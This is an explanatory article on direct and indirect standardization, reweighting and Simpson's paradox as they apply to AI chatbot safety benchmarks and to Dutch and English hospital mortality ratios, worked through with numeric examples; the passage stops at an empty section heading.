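# Standardizing and Reweighting AI Safety Measurements to the Population That Uses the System

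## Why an overall failure rate depends on the mix of uses

Standardization and reweighting are statistical methods for adjusting a failure rate measured on one set of cases to describe another. Hospital statisticians have long used them to compare death rates between places whose patients differ in age or illness. The same problem comes up with AI systems. A developer tests a chatbot on prompts its staff wrote, or a company publishes the share of its conversations that went wrong. A regulator or buyer then wants to know how often the system will fail for other people, who ask for different things.

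A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The denominator can be conversations, users, miles or patients, and the rate depends on which is used. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations from 1 million users in a week, and 1,000 of those conversations contain a failure, such as a reply that encourages self-harm. The rate is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. If each failure happened to a different user, 100 in every 100,000 users encountered one, but if the same 200 users account for all 1,000 failures, only 20 in every 100,000 did. Two companies' figures "per 100,000" may therefore not be comparable, because one may count conversations and the other users.

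### The overall rate as a weighted average

Some cases are riskier than others, so it helps to sort them into strata. A stratum is a group of cases that share a feature affecting risk, such as conversations about self-harm or miles driven on city streets. The mix is the share of all cases that falls in each stratum. The crude rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, with no adjustment for the mix. The target population is the set of users, tasks or miles whose failure rate we want to know, such as the pupils of a school about to buy a chatbot.

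Write w_k for the share of cases in stratum k and r_k for the failure rate inside it. The overall rate R is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ w_k r_k

This is an identity and involves no modelling. The failures in each stratum equal its number of cases times its failure rate, and R is the sum of those failures divided by the total number of cases. The shares have to use the same unit as the denominator, so a rate per conversation needs shares of conversations. Shares of users will give the wrong answer if some users have far more conversations than others.

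Each failure rate r_k measures how the system performs on one kind of case, while the weights w_k depend on who uses the system and for what. The overall failure rate R can therefore double in a month without any change to the system, just because more people start asking it difficult questions.

How much the mix matters depends on how much the share of each use differs between systems and how much the rates differ between uses. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project, which its maintainers accept or reject) from five AI coding agents. Maintainers accepted 82.1 per cent of documentation changes and 66.1 per cent of new features, so writing mostly documentation would raise an agent's overall rate. But documentation made up only about 9 to 17 per cent of each agent's work. Moving 8 per cent of an agent's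 pull requests from features to documentation would raise its acceptance rate by about 1.3 percentage points. That explains very little of the gap between OpenAI's Codex, which had 77.9 per cent of its pull requests accepted, and a rival agent, Devin, which had 61.6 per cent accepted. On bug fixes alone the gap was wider, at 83.0 against 45.6 per cent.

### When the crude rate reverses the order

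When the mixes of uses differ more, crude rates can rank two systems in the wrong order. In an invented example with two chatbots, a conversation counts as sensitive if it touches on something like self-harm or abuse.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 ordinary conversations | 2 | 4 |
| Failures per 100,000 sensitive conversations | 200 | 300 |
| Sensitive share of all conversations | 10% | 1% |
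| Crude rate per 100,000 conversations | 21.8 | 6.96 |

A's crude rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8, and B's is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 300 = 6.96. A fails less often in both kinds of conversation, yet its crude rate is about three times as high. With B's mix, A's rate would be 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.98. A's better performance therefore lowers its rate by 2.98 relative to B's, and its larger share of sensitive conversations adds 17.82. If B stayed the same, A's crude rate would still be higher as long as sensitive conversations made up more than about 2.5 per cent of A's traffic.

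A's crude rate of 21.8 is the right number for anyone who wants to know how many failures its current users encounter. It would mislead the school, because its pupils would bring the same questions to either chatbot and would be safer with A. The school needs a comparison that adjusts for the mix of uses. Direct standardization applies both chatbots' stratum rates to one common mix, while indirect standardization compares each chatbot's failures with the number expected for its own mix. Both methods assume that the difference in traffic is a confounder, meaning that it affects failures and the product did not cause it. If A's developer tried to attract distressed users, removing the difference would be over-adjustment.

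Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the observation back to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Bonovas and Piovani attribute it to an overlooked variable that both affects the outcome and is unevenly distributed between the groups being compared. In Simpson's own example, combining the data for men and women hid a difference in death rates rather than reversing it. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) recounts that he imagined 52 patients among whom treated and untreated people died at the same rate, 50 per cent. Among the men, however, 38 per cent of the treated died against 43 per cent of the untreated, and among the women, 56 per cent against 60 per cent.

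The best-known medical case is a real one. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones, among them open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon works through a small puncture in the back. They counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 millimetres. Nickerson and Brown give the counts by size of stone, which appear here as failures:

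| | Open surgery | Percutaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 6 of 87 (6.9%) | 36 of 270 (13.3%) |
| Large stones | 71 of 263 (27.0%) | 25 of 80 (31.3%) |
| All patients | 77 of 350 (22.0%) | 61 of 350 (17.4%) |

Open surgery failed less often than percutaneous surgery on both small and large stones, but more often overall. This happened because large stones are harder to clear, and they made up 75 per cent of the open operations but only 23 per cent of the percutaneous ones. With groups of this size, none of the three differences is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 per cent level, so the table is more reliable as an illustration of the arithmetic than as advice to patients.

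### Benchmark scores as averages with chosen weights

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, produces the same kind of weighted sum, with weights set by whoever wrote the test.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark for chatbots that the industry consortium MLCommons built. The official test set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard, from indiscriminate weapons to defamation. The overall score is the percentage of all replies that are unsafe, so each hazard has a weight of one twelfth. Contractors wrote the prompts because MLCommons considered it almost impossible to use recorded conversations, given users' privacy and the nature of the material. The top grade requires that no more than 0.1 per cent of replies be unsafe, or 100 per 100,000. But the prompts all simulate malicious or vulnerable users, so this limit is not comparable to a rate per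 100,000 everyday conversations.

Some averages do not measure the rate of anything in any population of users. One example is the Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, uses to rank models. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the index in late 2025. It gives equal weight to six tests, including tests of help with dual-use biology, overconfidence on difficult academic questions, and harmful actions in text-based adventure games. A person who cares much more about biology than about adventure games could reasonably rank the same models differently.

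The choice of weights can determine which model has the lower overall failure rate. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and proposed multiplying each category's failure rate by how common that category is in real use. They illustrated this with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and category shares from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A failure here means the model did not refuse a test prompt. Their data include two 2024 models that are useful to compare, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.

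| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Claude 3 Opus failures | Llama 3 8B failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Average with equal weights | | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Implied failures per 100,000 queries | | about 2,000 | about 1,370 |

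Equal weights favour Claude 3 Opus because it did better in three of the four categories. The WildChat shares favour Llama, which refused more of the sexual content that dominates the real queries. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models. That holds within a single category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share, but it does not necessarily hold for the total.

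*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect equal weights to understate the error users experience. The model treats the space of possible tasks as a line of length L, cut into regions of unequal length. A user lands in region i with probability X_i/L, where X_i is the region's length, and the expected squared error there is X_i/6, so longer regions get more use and have larger expected errors. A benchmark that counts each region once reports the simple average of X_i/6, while the average across users is Σ X_i²/(6L). If the cuts fall at random along the line (a Poisson process), the user average is twice the benchmark average. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people spend most of their time where the system is weakest. Developers who train hardest on the most common requests would produce the opposite pattern, so the direction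 of the bias needs to be measured for each system.

Weighting by use has its own drawback. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that they would almost disappear from the score, and few people would accept a safety measure that ignored them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues therefore also multiply by severity, which reintroduces a judgement about how bad each harm is. Probably the most useful thing a test's author can do is publish the result for every stratum, so that readers can apply their own weights. MLCommons partly does this by grading each hazard separately.

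### The assumption behind every reweighting

To estimate the failure rate in a target population, an analyst keeps each stratum's failure rate r_k from the sample and replaces its sample share w_k with its share of the target population. This works only if each stratum has the same failure rate in the target population as in the sample. The calculation can't show whether that assumption is true, because it produces a precise-looking number either way.

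The assumption that a stratum's failure rate carries over to a new population most often fails because the stratum is too coarse, grouping cases that have different failure rates and whose proportions can change. Suppose that three quarters of chatbot A's sensitive conversations are mild, with 50 failures per 100,000, and one quarter involve a person in acute danger, with 650 per 100,000. Together they give the rate of 200 in the first table. If A is then used by a population in which only 5 per cent of sensitive conversations are acute, the true rate in the stratum falls to 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 650 = 80. An analyst who knows only the category "sensitive" will still use 200, which is two and a half times the true rate, even if they know exactly how many sensitive conversations the new population has.

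Real test categories have this weakness. MLCommons commissioned psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory to examine the suicide and self-harm category in *AILuminate*. The psychiatrists developed an alternative evaluation based on levels of suicidal ideation, meaning whether and how strongly a prompt points to a person inclined to self-harm. The comparison of Claude 3 Opus with Llama has the same weakness. Its failure rates for sexual content come from prompts in a safety test, while its share of 5.93 per cent comes from what people typed into ChatGPT. If the typical real request is milder than the test prompts, neither model's failure rate applies to real requests.

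The obvious remedy is to use finer strata, and the coding agents give some idea of how finely the data may have to be split. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from the collection that Pinna and colleagues also used. Some carried a marker crediting a co-author, usually a human. Maintainers merged 53.8 per cent of the pull requests with the marker and 79.8 per cent of those without, which made human help look harmful. Much of this gap came from Codex, which supplied 65 per cent of the data, had a high merge rate and almost never used the marker. For four of the five agents, pull requests with the marker were merged more often than those without. The difference was 41.2 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 33.5 for Devin, but small enough to be chance for the other two of the four.

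When Yu, Wang and colleagues compared pull requests within the same software project, the advantage associated with human help shrank to 1.6 points for Devin. Copilot's advantage was still 36.2 points, but they found that its unmarked pull requests were mostly drafts with a single commit (one saved set of changes). Sorting by agent had combined these unfinished drafts with finished work. Among Copilot pull requests with several commits, again within the same project, the advantage was 4.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, this comparison included only 38 Copilot pull requests without the marker, too few to rule out a real effect of 20 points.

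## Dutch hospital death rates and the two ways to standardize

Since 2014, Dutch hospitals have had to publish a death ratio adjusted for the kinds of patients they treat. The ratio is calculated by indirect standardization. A known flaw of this method is that two hospitals that treat every kind of patient equally well can get different scores. Direct standardization avoids this flaw but is often impossible. The Dutch data show roughly how much the flaw matters.

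### The two calculations

Both methods grew out of actuarial work. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace indirect standardization to the eighteenth century and find both methods in a paper that the actuary Neison read to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844.

If stratum k has the share s_k in the common mix, direct standardization gives each system a

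directly standardized rate = Σ s_k r_k

For the two invented chatbots, applying A's rates to B's mix gave 3.98 failures per 100,000 conversations, compared with 6.96 for B, a ratio of 0.57.

Indirect standardization starts from a set of reference rates m_k, such as the national death rate for each kind of patient. The analyst applies them to the system's own mix w_k and its number of cases n, which gives the number of failures to expect. The result is the observed failures O divided by the expected failures E:

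observed-to-expected ratio = O / E = (n Σ w_k r_k) / (n Σ w_k m_k)

When the failures are deaths, the ratio of actual to expected failures is called a standardized mortality ratio. Hospitals usually multiply it by 100, so 120 means 20 per cent more deaths than expected. If chatbot B's rates are the reference, A's traffic should produce 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 300 = 33.6 failures per 100,000 conversations. It actually produces 21.8, a ratio of 0.65.

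The two methods disagree because A's advantage differs between the strata. Its failure rate is 0.50 times B's in ordinary conversations and 0.67 times B's in sensitive ones. Both methods average these two ratios, weighting each by the expected failures in that stratum. With A's mix, 89 per cent of the expected failures are in sensitive conversations, so the indirect result is close to 0.67. The direct method uses B's mix, for which the share is only 43 per cent, so its result is lower. Both results must lie between 0.50 and 0.67. If A had failed half as often as B in both strata, both methods would have given 0.50 for any mix.

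Indirect standardization needs less data because O is a single total, so the analyst doesn't need to know which strata the failures happened in. Keiding and Clayton give an example from 1905, when statisticians were studying the fall in the English birth rate. English records did not give the mother's age, so they used Swedish birth rates for each age to work out how many births to expect. An analyst could do much the same for an AI company that published its total failures and its mix of uses, but not the failures for each use.

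### The Dutch ratio

According to Statistics Netherlands' *HSMR 2024 Methodological Report*, Brian Jarman started calculating hospital standardized mortality ratios for England in 1999 and for the Netherlands in 2005. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) examined an early version of the Dutch ratio, which covered 50 groups of diagnoses that accounted for 80 per cent of hospital deaths. Each group had its own logistic regression, a model of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here death in hospital. The predictors included age, sex, diagnosis, urgency of admission, social deprivation and the Charlson index, a score for other illnesses such as cancer, dementia and diabetes. Together, the 50 models used 4,031,829 admissions from 2003 to 2009.

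For a patient with characteristics x, such a model gives the probability of death as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·x))

where the coefficients β come from the data of all hospitals together. The sum of p over a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. A regression is useful here because a full table of every age, diagnosis and illness would have thousands of cells, most of them nearly empty. The price is an assumption about how the effects combine. Each diagnosis group has one national effect of urgency, for example, and the model has no way to represent a hospital that is unusually good with emergencies.

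Statistics Netherlands, which now calculates the ratio, has since increased the number of diagnosis groups to 158. It shows that a hospital's overall ratio is the average of its ratios for the separate diagnoses, weighted by expected deaths. Because each hospital has its own weights, one hospital could in theory have a higher ratio than another for every diagnosis but a lower ratio overall. For example, one hospital might have ratios of 110 and 60 for two diagnoses, and another might have 100 and 50. If the first diagnosis accounts for 10 per cent of expected deaths at the first hospital and 90 per cent at the second, their overall ratios are 65 and 95. This is Simpson's paradox again, and it can occur even though the ratios are already adjusted. Statistics Netherlands therefore advises caution in comparing two hospitals' ratios, though each hospital can compare its own with the national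 average of 100.

### Equal hospitals with unequal scores

Pouw and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two imaginary hospitals that each have 5,000 patients a year and differ only in their mix of urgent and non-urgent patients. In both, 3 per cent of urgent patients and 4 per cent of non-urgent patients die. The expected rates from the national model are 6 per cent for urgent patients and 2 per cent for non-urgent patients.

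| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Non-urgent patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Observed deaths | 30 + 160 = 190 | 120 + 40 = 160 |
| Expected deaths | 60 + 80 = 140 | 240 + 20 = 260 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio × 100 | 136 | 61 |

Any patient would run the same risk in either hospital, yet hospital A appears to have 36 per cent more deaths than expected and hospital B almost 40 per cent fewer.

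The cause is an interaction between hospital and patient type, meaning that urgency has a different effect on the risk of death in these hospitals than in the country as a whole. Both hospitals have half the national death rate for urgent patients and twice the national rate for non-urgent ones. Urgent patients make up 43 per cent of A's expected deaths and 92 per cent of B's, so B's ratio mostly reflects the low death rate for urgent patients. Without the interaction, the difference in patient mix would not affect the ratios. For example, if both hospitals had death rates 10 per cent above the national rate in both groups, both would score 110.

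Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem. Keiding and Clayton give the standard error of the ratio as roughly √O / E, which is 10 points for hospital A and 5 for hospital B. The gap of about 75 points is nearly seven times its standard error, so it would be significant by any ordinary test, and more data would only make it look more certain.

Direct standardization compares the two hospitals fairly, and they tie because they have the same death rates and the method applies them to the same patient mix. Whether they do better than the national average depends on which patient mix is used. On A's mix, both hospitals would have 36 per cent more deaths than the national rates imply, and on B's mix both would have 38 per cent fewer. They would match the national figure if 40 per cent of patients were urgent.

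The statistician Udny Yule described the general problem in 1934. Each observed-to-expected ratio soundly compares one population with the reference, but dividing one ratio by another doesn't soundly compare the two populations, because the weights differ. Keiding and Clayton report that Yule judged the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

Heijink, Koolman and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring and explaining mortality in Dutch hospitals*, argue that the indirect method suits society's point of view because it evaluates each hospital on the patients it actually treats. Under direct standardization, a hospital would have a reason to concentrate on patients who are rare in its own wards but common in the country, because each would carry a large weight. Heijink and colleagues accept that someone choosing a hospital needs direct standardization. But even that gives only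 an average over a standard set of patients, and a person with a broken hip would rather know each hospital's death rate for people their age with broken hips.

### Sixty-one real hospitals

Pouw and colleagues analysed 61 Dutch hospitals to see whether any of this affects real scores. In 2009 the hospitals' ratios ranged from 68 to 132. Fifteen hospitals had significantly fewer deaths than expected and seven had significantly more.

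They first tested for the interaction that causes the problem, and found that the effect of urgency on the risk of death differed significantly between hospitals in 19 of the 50 diagnosis groups. Chance alone would produce two or three such results at the 5 per cent level, so the interactions are real in a statistical sense. But they may not all reflect differences in care. The test included only hospital, urgency and their interaction, so it would also pick up a hospital whose urgent patients were unusually old.

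Pouw and colleagues then split each hospital's patients into urgent and non-urgent. They kept the observed and expected death rates in each group but replaced the hospital's own mix of the two groups with the average mix of all 61 hospitals. The changes in the ratios ranged from −2.6 per cent (from 110 to 107) to +5.5 per cent (from 79 to 83), and averaged less than one point. The same fifteen hospitals were significantly below 100 and the same seven were significantly above it.

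The effect was this small largely because the hospitals had similar mixes of urgent and non-urgent patients. Urgent patients made up between 60 and 68 per cent of admissions in the middle half of the hospitals. If urgent patients are three times as likely to die, as in the imaginary example, moving from 60 to 68 per cent raises their share of expected deaths from 82 to 86 per cent. If a hospital scored 80 on urgent patients and 120 on non-urgent ones, that shift would lower its overall ratio by only about 2 points.

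Differences in patients' other illnesses, measured by Charlson scores, had a larger effect. When Pouw and colleagues gave every hospital the average distribution of Charlson scores, the hospitals' results changed by between −6.7 and +29.5 per cent. Eight hospitals moved into a different category, for example from average to significantly worse than expected. The largest change took one hospital from 95 to 123, and from 23rd place to 57th. Only 7 of the 50 diagnosis groups had a significant interaction between hospital and Charlson score, so even a few interactions can change results considerably when hospitals' patient mixes differ enough.

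It is unclear how much of that difference in mix is real. Statistics Netherlands found that Dutch hospitals varied widely in how they recorded patients' other illnesses, and the number of illnesses recorded nationally rose strongly until 2014. Some hospitals in Pouw and colleagues' data may therefore have had ordinary patients who looked unusual only because of how the hospital recorded their illnesses, a problem that better standardization would not correct.

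Equalizing one factor at a time probably understates the total effect, since hospitals also differ in age, diagnosis and everything else in the model. Pouw and colleagues also tested more extreme changes by giving each hospital the mix of every other hospital in turn. Changing the urgency mix this way would have moved 10 of the 61 hospitals into a different category at least once, and most of those 10 were already close to a boundary. Changing the Charlson index mix would have moved 35 hospitals.

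### When a hospital has no patients of some kind

Direct standardization may be fairer, but the Netherlands doesn't use it because it requires every hospital's death rate in every stratum. A hospital with no patients in a stratum has no rate to use. With five patients and no deaths, a hospital has an observed rate of 0 per cent, but one death would have made it 20 per cent. If such patients are common nationally, the calculation may give that unreliable rate a large weight.

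Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, show how badly this can go wrong by comparing an invented hospital that admits no children with one that does. The hospital without children has a death rate 20 per cent higher than the other's for the kinds of patients both treat.

| | Children | Adults | Elderly | Directly standardized rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients nationally | 25% | 50% | 25% | |
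| Hospital 1, deaths per 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Hospital 2, deaths per 100 | none treated | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Hospital 2 now appears 20 per cent better because the calculation in effect assumes no deaths among a quarter of its patients. Dividing its result by 0.75, the sum of the weights actually used, raises its rate to 16, about 7 per cent worse than hospital 1. That is still too favourable to hospital 2, because children are a high-risk group and remain in hospital 1's average. Leaving children out for both hospitals gives rates of 16 for hospital 2 and 13.3 for hospital 1. This correctly shows hospital 2 to be 20 per cent worse, but only for adults and the elderly. A claim about all patients requires every stratum of the target population to occur in the sample, a condition called support.

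Such gaps are normal when there are many predictors. Nicholl and colleagues studied about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals in 2007/8, using a risk model that distinguished more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had combinations with no patients, and the weights for the remaining combinations often added up to less than 0.8. Indirect standardization avoids the problem because a hospital with no children has no expected deaths among children. Unlike hospitals, people who test AI systems can write prompts for a stratum that is missing from a product's traffic, but samples of real conversations have the same gaps.

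### Standardizing over bands of risk

As a remedy, Nicholl and colleagues propose sorting patients by their predicted risk of death. They reason that a difference in case-mix biases a comparison only if it leads to a difference in risk. If an older patient in hospital for a planned operation has the same chance of dying as a younger emergency patient, treating one rather than the other doesn't change a hospital's crude death rate.

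The method, which they call direct risk standardization, has four steps:

1. Fit one logistic regression to the patients of all hospitals together, as for indirect standardization, and calculate each patient's predicted risk.
2. Divide the patients into bands of similar predicted risk. Nicholl and colleagues used 20 bands for the English hospitals and recommend about 10 in most cases.
3. Calculate each hospital's observed death rate in each band.
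4. Average these rates, using as weights each band's share of all patients in all hospitals.

Dividing the result by the overall death rate puts it on the same scale as an observed-to-expected ratio. If the risk bands all cover an equal range of risk, some hospitals may have no patients in the highest ones. If they all contain the same number of patients, the low-risk bands may contain no deaths, because only about 5 per cent of patients die in hospital. Nicholl and colleagues therefore chose bands with roughly equal numbers of deaths.

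In the 146 English hospitals, the new scores were very close to the ordinary observed-to-expected ratios. They differed more from the scores given by conventional direct standardization with rescaled weights. Two of the eight worst hospitals by that method were not among the worst 40 by the new one. The number of bands made little difference, as hospital rankings with 10 bands and with 25 bands had a correlation of 0.998. Nicholl and colleagues also tried the method on 18,668 emergency admissions to nine centres in Britain and abroad, and no centre's score differed by more than 0.03 from its observed-to-expected ratio.

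In the example with scores of 136 and 61, the method would correctly show the two hospitals as tied, because urgent and non-urgent patients have different expected risks and would fall into separate bands. It would work less well if a hospital's strengths and weaknesses fell within the same band. Suppose two kinds of patient both have a predicted risk of 5 per cent, but two equally good hospitals each lose 3 per cent of one kind and 7 per cent of the other. If the safer kind makes up 80 per cent of the first hospital's patients in the band and 20 per cent of the second's, the hospitals' death rates in the band are 3.8 and 6.2 per cent. More bands would not separate these patients, because their predicted risk is the same.

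The method scores the hospital without children in the same way, by assuming that its results with children at a given risk would match its results with adults at that risk. This may be reasonable for ranking general hospitals, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to send a child there.

### Where the flaw matters more

For general hospitals, the Dutch and English results suggest that the choice between direct and indirect standardization makes little practical difference. Nicholl and colleagues think the choice of risk model probably matters more. They say they don't know how far their findings depend on their examples, in which the hospitals had similar patients.

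Intensive care for newborn babies is a harder case, because British units specialize by design. Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, used records of 7,243 very premature babies in 11 units. They applied one unit's death rates at each level of risk to another unit's babies, so that the two units performed identically and their observed-to-expected ratios could differ only because of the mix of babies. They then divided one ratio by the other, which would give 1 if there were no bias. The results ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 among the three units that offered the full range of care, and from 0.79 to 1.56 among the eight local units, which mostly treated less premature babies. Between units of different types the result reached 1.68, so one unit could appear to have 68 per cent more deaths than another that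 was equally good.

The highest figures came from the death rates of a single local unit with 236 babies and 11 deaths. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from so few deaths may exaggerate the bias. A bias of 20 per cent would still be enough to hide or reverse many real differences.

They also tested whether the overlap between two units' mixes could warn of bias, and found it unreliable. Five comparisons had a bias of more than 20 per cent even though the overlap was above 0.9, where 1 means identical mixes. This happens because the bias also depends on how unevenly a unit's death rates depart from the reference rates. The observed-to-expected ratio in each stratum is therefore more useful. If all of a system's stratum ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1, its overall ratio must too, whatever its mix. If they range from 0.5 to 2, as in Pouw and colleagues' example, the overall ratio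 depends heavily on who the users are.

A separate problem arises when one provider supplies much of the data behind the reference rates. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove that such a provider's ratio moves towards 1 as it grows, because its own data increasingly determine the reference rates. In extreme cases, its ratio can improve when more of its patients die. Suppose a hospital has 130 observed deaths and 100 expected, and treats 80 per cent of the country's patients in some stratum. One more death in that stratum adds 1 to its observed deaths, but it raises the national rate enough to add 0.8 to its expected deaths. The hospital's ratio therefore falls from 1.300 to 1.2996 (131 / 100.8). Roessler and colleagues recommend taking the reference rates from a separate set of hospitals where possible. A regulator who pooled several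 chatbots' conversations to calculate reference rates would face the same problem if most of the conversations came from one company.

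## English hospital league tables and what adjusted death rates measure

For most general hospitals, the choice between direct and indirect standardization changes the ratio only slightly, and it matters much less than how people interpret a high ratio. In England, the press and the health service came to treat a high ratio as a sign of poor care, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it is one.

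### League tables and Mid Staffordshire

Jarman, Cook and colleagues (1999), in *Explaining differences in English hospital death rates using routinely collected data*, looked for the factors that best explained why death ratios varied between hospitals. Jarman's group at Imperial College London, the Dr Foster Unit, developed the ratio further, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence used it in annual league tables from 2001. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, quote a 2007 guide in which the company called the ratios "an effective way to measure and compare clinical performance, safety and quality".

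The ratio's most famous case is Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, give its history from the Dr Foster Unit's perspective. In April 2007 the guide published a ratio of 127 for the trust for 2005/06. The trust set up a group to investigate its death rate, but put much of its effort into checking whether poor record-keeping explained the figure. Meanwhile the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, rated the trust between fair and good, based largely on the trust's self-assessment. Further reports of high mortality and a campaign by local people led the Commission to investigate emergency care there from March to October 2008, and it found poor standards and unnecessary deaths.

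Several more official inquiries followed. In 2013 the government's Keogh review chose 14 other trusts for inspection because their mortality ratios had been higher than expected for two years running.

Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, object that Mid Staffordshire was also blamed for 400 "excess deaths" on the basis of the ratio. Excess deaths are observed deaths minus expected deaths. Bad care could explain the excess, but so could patients who were sicker than their records showed.

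### When the same label means different risks

Adjusting for case-mix assumes that a recorded characteristic, such as "emergency admission", carries the same risk in every hospital. Relying on this assumption when it is false is called the constant risk fallacy. In the Dutch example of two equally good hospitals with ratios of 136 and 61, the assumption failed because both hospitals really had unusual death rates for urgent patients. It can also fail because hospitals apply labels differently, in which case adjustment can make a fair comparison unfair.

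Mohammed and colleagues show this with two imaginary hospitals that differ only in their record-keeping. Both admit 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of comorbidity, meaning illnesses besides the main one, and each hospital has 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records all the illnesses, and hospital B misses many of them.

| Recorded comorbidity score | National risk of death | Patients in hospital A | Patients in hospital B |
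|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,283 |
| 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,483 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,000 | 1,184 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 57% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | | 1,500 | 743 |
| Observed deaths | | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Ratio × 100 | | 100 | 202 |

The crude death rates correctly show no difference between the hospitals. After adjustment, hospital B appears twice as deadly, because its records make its patients look healthier than they are.

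This problem can arise even when records are accurate. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 emergency admissions and 1,100 deaths, exactly as many as expected. It then admits another 2,000 people with minor complaints, whom other hospitals would treat and send home. If 10 of them die, observed deaths rise to 1,110. But if the model classes these patients only as emergencies, expected deaths rise to 1,210, so the ratio falls from 100 to 92 with no change in anyone's care. The same problem would arise if two chatbot companies had different rules for labelling a conversation "sensitive". The company that used the label more freely would have more expected failures and therefore a lower ratio.

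*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* points out that even an admission may not mean the same thing at every hospital. A patient who goes home four times and dies during a fifth stay counts as one death in five admissions, whereas the same patient kept in throughout would count as one death in one admission.

To see whether this happens in practice, Mohammed and colleagues studied about 286,000 admissions to four West Midlands hospitals, including Mid Staffordshire, between April 2005 and October 2007. The hospitals' ratios ranged from 88 to about 140. The researchers took the Dr Foster model's predicted risk of death for each patient, then tested whether the effect of each characteristic in each hospital differed from the effect the model assumed.

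Sex and social deprivation passed the test, and age had only a tiny discrepancy, but comorbidity failed. Each extra point on the comorbidity score raised the odds of death by 7 per cent more than the model allowed in one hospital, and by 8 per cent less in another. Over the full range of the score, these differences come to 50 per cent more and 39 per cent less. Emergency admission had far larger discrepancies, raising the odds of death by 38 to 355 per cent more than the model allowed, depending on the hospital and the year.

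There is fairly strong evidence that coding caused the comorbidity discrepancy. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most diagnoses per patient and had the highest average comorbidity score, 1.54, while the other three averaged about 1 or less. Yet its emergency admissions, lengths of stay and crude death rate did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over the years, the discrepancy shrank, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

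Mohammed and colleagues' explanation for the emergency discrepancy is weaker. They point to emergency patients who left or died on the day they arrived. These patients made up between 10.4 and 20.4 per cent of emergency admissions, depending on the hospital and year, and 46 in every 1,000 of them died, compared with 107 in every 1,000 of those who stayed longer. At those rates, raising their share from 10.4 to 20.4 per cent would lower a hospital's emergency death rate by only about 6 per cent, which is much too little on its own to explain why one hospital scored 88 and another about 140.

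Another possible reason is that some hospitals treated emergency patients badly, so their high ratios were correct. Mohammed and colleagues accept that no statistical test can distinguish this from a difference in labelling. The largest emergency discrepancy, 355 per cent, was at Mid Staffordshire in 2006/07, and the Healthcare Commission later found poor standards in emergency care there. The result that made the ratio look unreliable may therefore partly have reflected the poor care it was meant to detect.

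A useful rule is to adjust for values that would be recorded the same way if the patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age and home address would stay the same, but the list of recorded illnesses might not. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model that follows this idea by predicting deaths from blood tests and vital signs. Two hospitals might label the same unconscious patient "stroke" and "syncope" (fainting), but they would get much the same blood results. Such a model could still go wrong if hospitals differed in which patients they tested.

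### How far coding moves the ratio

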